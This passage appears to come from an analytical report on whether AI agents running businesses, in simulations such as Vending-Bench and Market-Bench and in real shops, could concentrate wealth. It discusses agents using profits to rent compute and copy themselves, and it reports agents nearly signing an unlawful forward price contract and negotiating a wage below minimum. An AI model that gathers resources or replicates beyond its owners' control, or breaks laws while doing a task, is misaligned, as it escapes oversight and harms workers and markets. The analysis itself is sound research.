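The right unit to count depends on who decides what happens to the money. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe trading algorithms on financial exchanges as a society of firms, not of algorithms, because the algorithms interact in huge numbers but rigidly follow strategies that firms have programmed. By that standard, Andon Market's money should be counted as Andon Labs's, since Andon Labs can overrule Luna on any large purchase. If an owner stopped checking and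 let an agent move money freely, a count by legal owner would miss the agent's control.

Ownership and control can also differ within one company. If the 60 agents in the example set their prices together, customers face a dominant seller. If the agents compete with each other and the owner only collects the profits, the owner is just as rich but customers have more choice. In that case, the HHI of 0.364 measures the concentration of wealth accurately but overstates the market power.

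A third possible unit is the developer of the underlying model. Google's Gemini models, for example, ran the two most profitable retailers in Market-Bench. Although the profit in a real market would go to the shops' owners, a count by developer would show how much of the market depends on one company's models and is therefore exposed to the same mistakes.

Most simulations give each agent its own account, so they can't show how agents with a common owner would act together. If a few agents end up with most of the resources, that could support a worry about AI systems gathering resources for themselves. Concentration among a few owners supports a different worry, that people or companies who can afford many good agents will gain more than those who can't.

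### Why simulations may overstate accumulation

Owners often take profits out of a business, which slows or stops its growth. The table uses the earlier example of 99 agents that grow by 1% a week and one that grows by 2%.

| What happens to profits | Fast agent's growth | Others' growth | Time until the fast agent holds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reinvest everything | 2% | 1% | 9 years |
| A tax takes 20% from all agents | 1.6% | 0.8% | 11 years |
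| All owners withdraw 80% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 44 years |
| Only the fast agent's owner withdraws 80% | 0.4% | 1% | Never |

The tax barely matters here because it is the same for everyone, but an owner who needs money can end the agent's rise by making withdrawals. Wossnig's foreign company likewise lost its whole share of the capital stock when it stopped reinvesting. Withdrawals don't make the owner poorer, though. If the owner saves the money, withdrawals reduce concentration among agents but leave concentration among owners much the same.

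New competitors are probably a bigger obstacle, because an agent's main advantage may be a model that anyone can rent. If the other 99 agents switch to the fast agent's model after a year and then grow as quickly as it does, the fast agent stays 1.67 times as rich as each of them and never holds more than about 1.7% of the total. To keep its advantage, it would need something its rivals can't buy, such as private data, a brand or exclusive suppliers.

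Simulations also leave out most laws. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed a price for onions months ahead, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began to negotiate a guard's wage of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. An agent in a simulation could have done both and kept the savings.

Simulated customers are also easier to deal with. They compare prices and buy, whereas Anthropic's employees invented stories to get discounts. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that cites Andon Labs' figures, reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average in the Vending-Bench simulation, compared with $844 for a human. It also reports that the first real shop lost money, but that shop used a different model from the ones IntuitionLabs names, so the contrast doesn't measure the gap between simulation and deployment.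 Anthropic cites Vending-Bench as an example of how simulations "only get you so far".

### Why they may understate it

Some simulations used models that have since been replaced, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Market-Bench. An agent that writes invalid bids or orders eggs for a kitchen without a stove won't accumulate much even if it is inclined to, and its successor may not make those mistakes. This problem matters less for CEO Arena and CoffeeBench, which include GPT-6 Astra. Their short horizons are a more serious limit, because a lead too small to notice in 90 days could be decisive after several years.

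Real businesses can also raise outside capital, which none of the simulated firms above could do. Mediafax reports that Luna successfully applied for a loan when its budget ran short, though a lender would probably have relied more on Andon Labs' credit than on Luna's. Borrowing lets a profitable agent expand before it has saved the money, but it can ruin an unprofitable one sooner.

The largest omission from these simulations may be copying. Each simulated agent runs as a single copy and can't use its profits to rent computing power and run more. Suppose an agent costs $50 a week to run and brings in $60. A single copy would make a profit of $260 in 26 weeks. If the agent could spend all its profit on new copies, and each copy found equally good customers, the number of copies would grow by 20% a week. After 26 weeks there would be about 114, with a combined profit of about $1,140 a week.

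The growth would end when the copies ran out of new customers and started taking business from each other. It also requires an agent that earns more than it costs; copying Luna would multiply its losses. When each agent is counted separately, 114 equal copies look like a competitive market, even though one owner or decision-maker might control them all.

In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which people can hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. The announcement, as quoted by Slashdot, describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. It could make accumulation harder by letting thousands of rivals start up cheaply, or easier by letting one owner run hundreds of businesses. A simulated market with a fixed number of participants can't show which effect is larger.

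Lee and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a valid society of AI agents. They require four properties: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population that interacts over time. They say economic simulations have competing objectives but are small and tightly constrained, often with only two agents and a fixed protocol. The social network Moltbook has a large population of agents, but outsiders can't tell how much the agents act on their own decisions and how much their users tell them what to post.

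Lee and colleagues' criteria for a society of agents are a proposal, and an agent could gather resources in a group that doesn't meet all of them. For example, one firm can dominate the rest in a group of only eight. The criteria also exclude agents on the open internet if they have no common rules or way to settle disputes, yet an agent with a bank account there would face fewer checks on what it gathers than any agent in the simulated markets.
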